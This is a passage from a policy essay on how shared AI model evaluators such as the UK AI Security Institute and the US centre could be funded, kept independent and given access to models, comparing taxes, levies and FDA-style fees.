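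Some tests are also dangerous to publish. Publishing a test built on unknown software flaws would give attackers those flaws, and a detailed test of biological-weapons knowledge could show an attacker what to learn. Followers can't run tests that are kept secret, but a shared evaluator could run them on every developer's models and would need to buy the materials only once. At the prices EquiStamp quoted, 41 software flaws would cost one evaluator about $2 million to $4 million, while four developers each buying their own set would pay about $8 million to $16 million in total.

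Test questions are harder to keep secret when the model is closed, because the developer can record any questions sent to the developer's servers. The evaluator would need either a binding promise that the developer won't record them or a copy of the model on secure machines. An evaluator can run an open-weight model on its own chips without revealing the questions to the developer.

The software for running tests contains no secret questions, so an evaluator can share it freely. The UK's AISI publishes a free framework called Inspect. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, and argue that with continued government support it could significantly lower costs for new testing companies. The best compromise is probably to publish the software, general methods and some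 sample tasks, while keeping the scored tasks secret and replacing any that leak.

### Government evaluators

The British and American governments already run evaluators that test several companies' models. UK AISI has £66 million per financial year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute but did not say over what period (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

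The US centre, CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. If thorough tests cost $5 million per model, that would pay for testing two models and nothing else. In June a House committee unanimously backed a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called this insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need.

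Neither evaluator can force a developer to hand over a model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release. In the United States, leading developers also give the centre access voluntarily, and Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, doubt that existing law lets the president require it. They argue that companies would still accept a two- or three-week test before release, because the alternatives are a compulsory review or blame for an attack that testing could have prevented. The European Commission has the power to evaluate models itself, but its evaluation unit is small.

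Companies can withdraw voluntary access at short notice. In September 2026 the White House asked leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI regained access after 17 days. Some outside evaluators now get only a few days with a model before its release, so a 17-day interruption could make them miss the whole testing period.

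Evaluators that depend on a company's goodwill may also struggle to publish their findings. On November 30, Commons committee chair Liam Byrne told Prime Minister Andy Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham called for independent experts, possibly based inside the companies, to check how developers manage risks. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

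Governments test some followers' models without the developers volunteering. The AI Security Institute measured the hacking skills of the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and it assessed Kimi K3 with the US centre. The developers and their customers received this information at public expense, but only after the models were released. A follower that keeps its weights private and declines to cooperate is harder to assess, because an evaluator can reach the model only through the service ordinary customers use, with its filters on.

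### The independence of the US centre

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to transfer three of the US centre's senior officials to the White House. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November 8 Associated Press report carried by ABC News, cites two former officials who said the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

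The centre was already unstable. In April the administration hired a director and fired them within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could give the centre more influence and money. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. The AP's report relies partly on anonymous sources and doesn't show that anyone has changed a finding. But the lack of published reports from the centre makes it harder for outsiders to check.

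A shared evaluator needs the trust of competing companies. Moonshot, for example, has little reason to give an unreleased model to an office that answers to the White House, whose science adviser accused the company of copying Anthropic. American developers could also worry that the evaluator would favour companies with better political connections. It would help to give the director a fixed term and to require the evaluator by law to publish at least a summary of each assessment, except for dangerous details.

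### Who should pay

Governments could fund an evaluator through general taxes, an industry levy, or a fee for each assessment. The FDA relies heavily on fees. Since 2012, makers of generic drugs have paid it to review their applications, plus annual fees for their factories and approved products. The application fee was about $322,000 in fiscal 2025. The annual product fee depends on how many approved generics a company owns, and companies with the fewest pay a tenth of what those with the most pay. The fees fund the FDA's work on generics, and none of the money goes to the company that ran the original trials.

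Generic manufacturers accepted the fees partly because the FDA had a backlog of more than 2,000 applications and promised faster decisions in return. AI developers might accept a similar bargain. An evaluator with more staff could start testing as soon as a model was ready, and a shorter delay may be worth more to a developer than the fee.

The FDA can collect these fees because a company can't sell a generic drug without its approval. In a voluntary system, a fee gives developers another reason to skip the test. If a company in the example had to pay $24 million for an assessment, it would save that money and avoid the delay by releasing its model untested. If it instead owed a levy whether or not it submitted the model, it would avoid only the delay. A levy is therefore better than a fee when testing is voluntary, though fees suit a system where testing is compulsory.

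A levy based on revenue would collect almost nothing from developers that give away their weights. A government could charge the companies that host such models instead, though people who run the weights on their own chips would still pay nothing. Funding the evaluator from general taxes avoids this problem, because the government can test a model whether or not its developer contributes. But the evaluator then depends on annual budgets, which have given the US centre about an eighth of its British counterpart's funding.

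An evaluator that depends on the industry for money may be less willing to criticise it. Every five years, the FDA negotiates with manufacturers over what they will get in return for their fees, and Congress then renews the fees. Donations would make an evaluator more directly dependent. According to HM Treasury, OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200 million in model credits to a planned British biosecurity laboratory. The laboratory will look for biological threats rather than assess the companies' models, but an evaluator that relied on such gifts could lose them by publishing a damaging result. A levy fixed in law would give companies less influence.

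### Whether public testing ends free-riding

If a tax-funded evaluator tests every model for free, followers no longer gain a cost advantage over the leader by skipping tests. In the example, taxpayers pay the $132 million. The leader still loses sales because of the delay, but testing no longer has to save it a further $60 million to be worthwhile. That makes voluntary testing more likely, although a follower that refuses to wait for the results still reaches the market sooner.

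Whether taxpayers get value for money depends on how much harm the tests prevent. If testing all four models reduces the chance of a $10 billion cyberattack by two percentage points, the expected benefit is $200 million, which is more than the $132 million cost. But if the developers would have run equally good tests themselves, taxpayers have paid for no extra safety.

Public money is most useful for work that companies would not do themselves, such as developing methods that anyone can use, keeping tests that are too dangerous to publish, and assessing open-weight models whose developers neither test them nor pay for testing. For a profitable closed model, a compulsory fee puts the cost on the developer and its customers. A government could start with the open-weight models that people in its country use most, because it can test them without anyone's permission. The results would come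 too late to stop a release, but hospitals, banks and software companies could use them to decide which attacks to prepare for.
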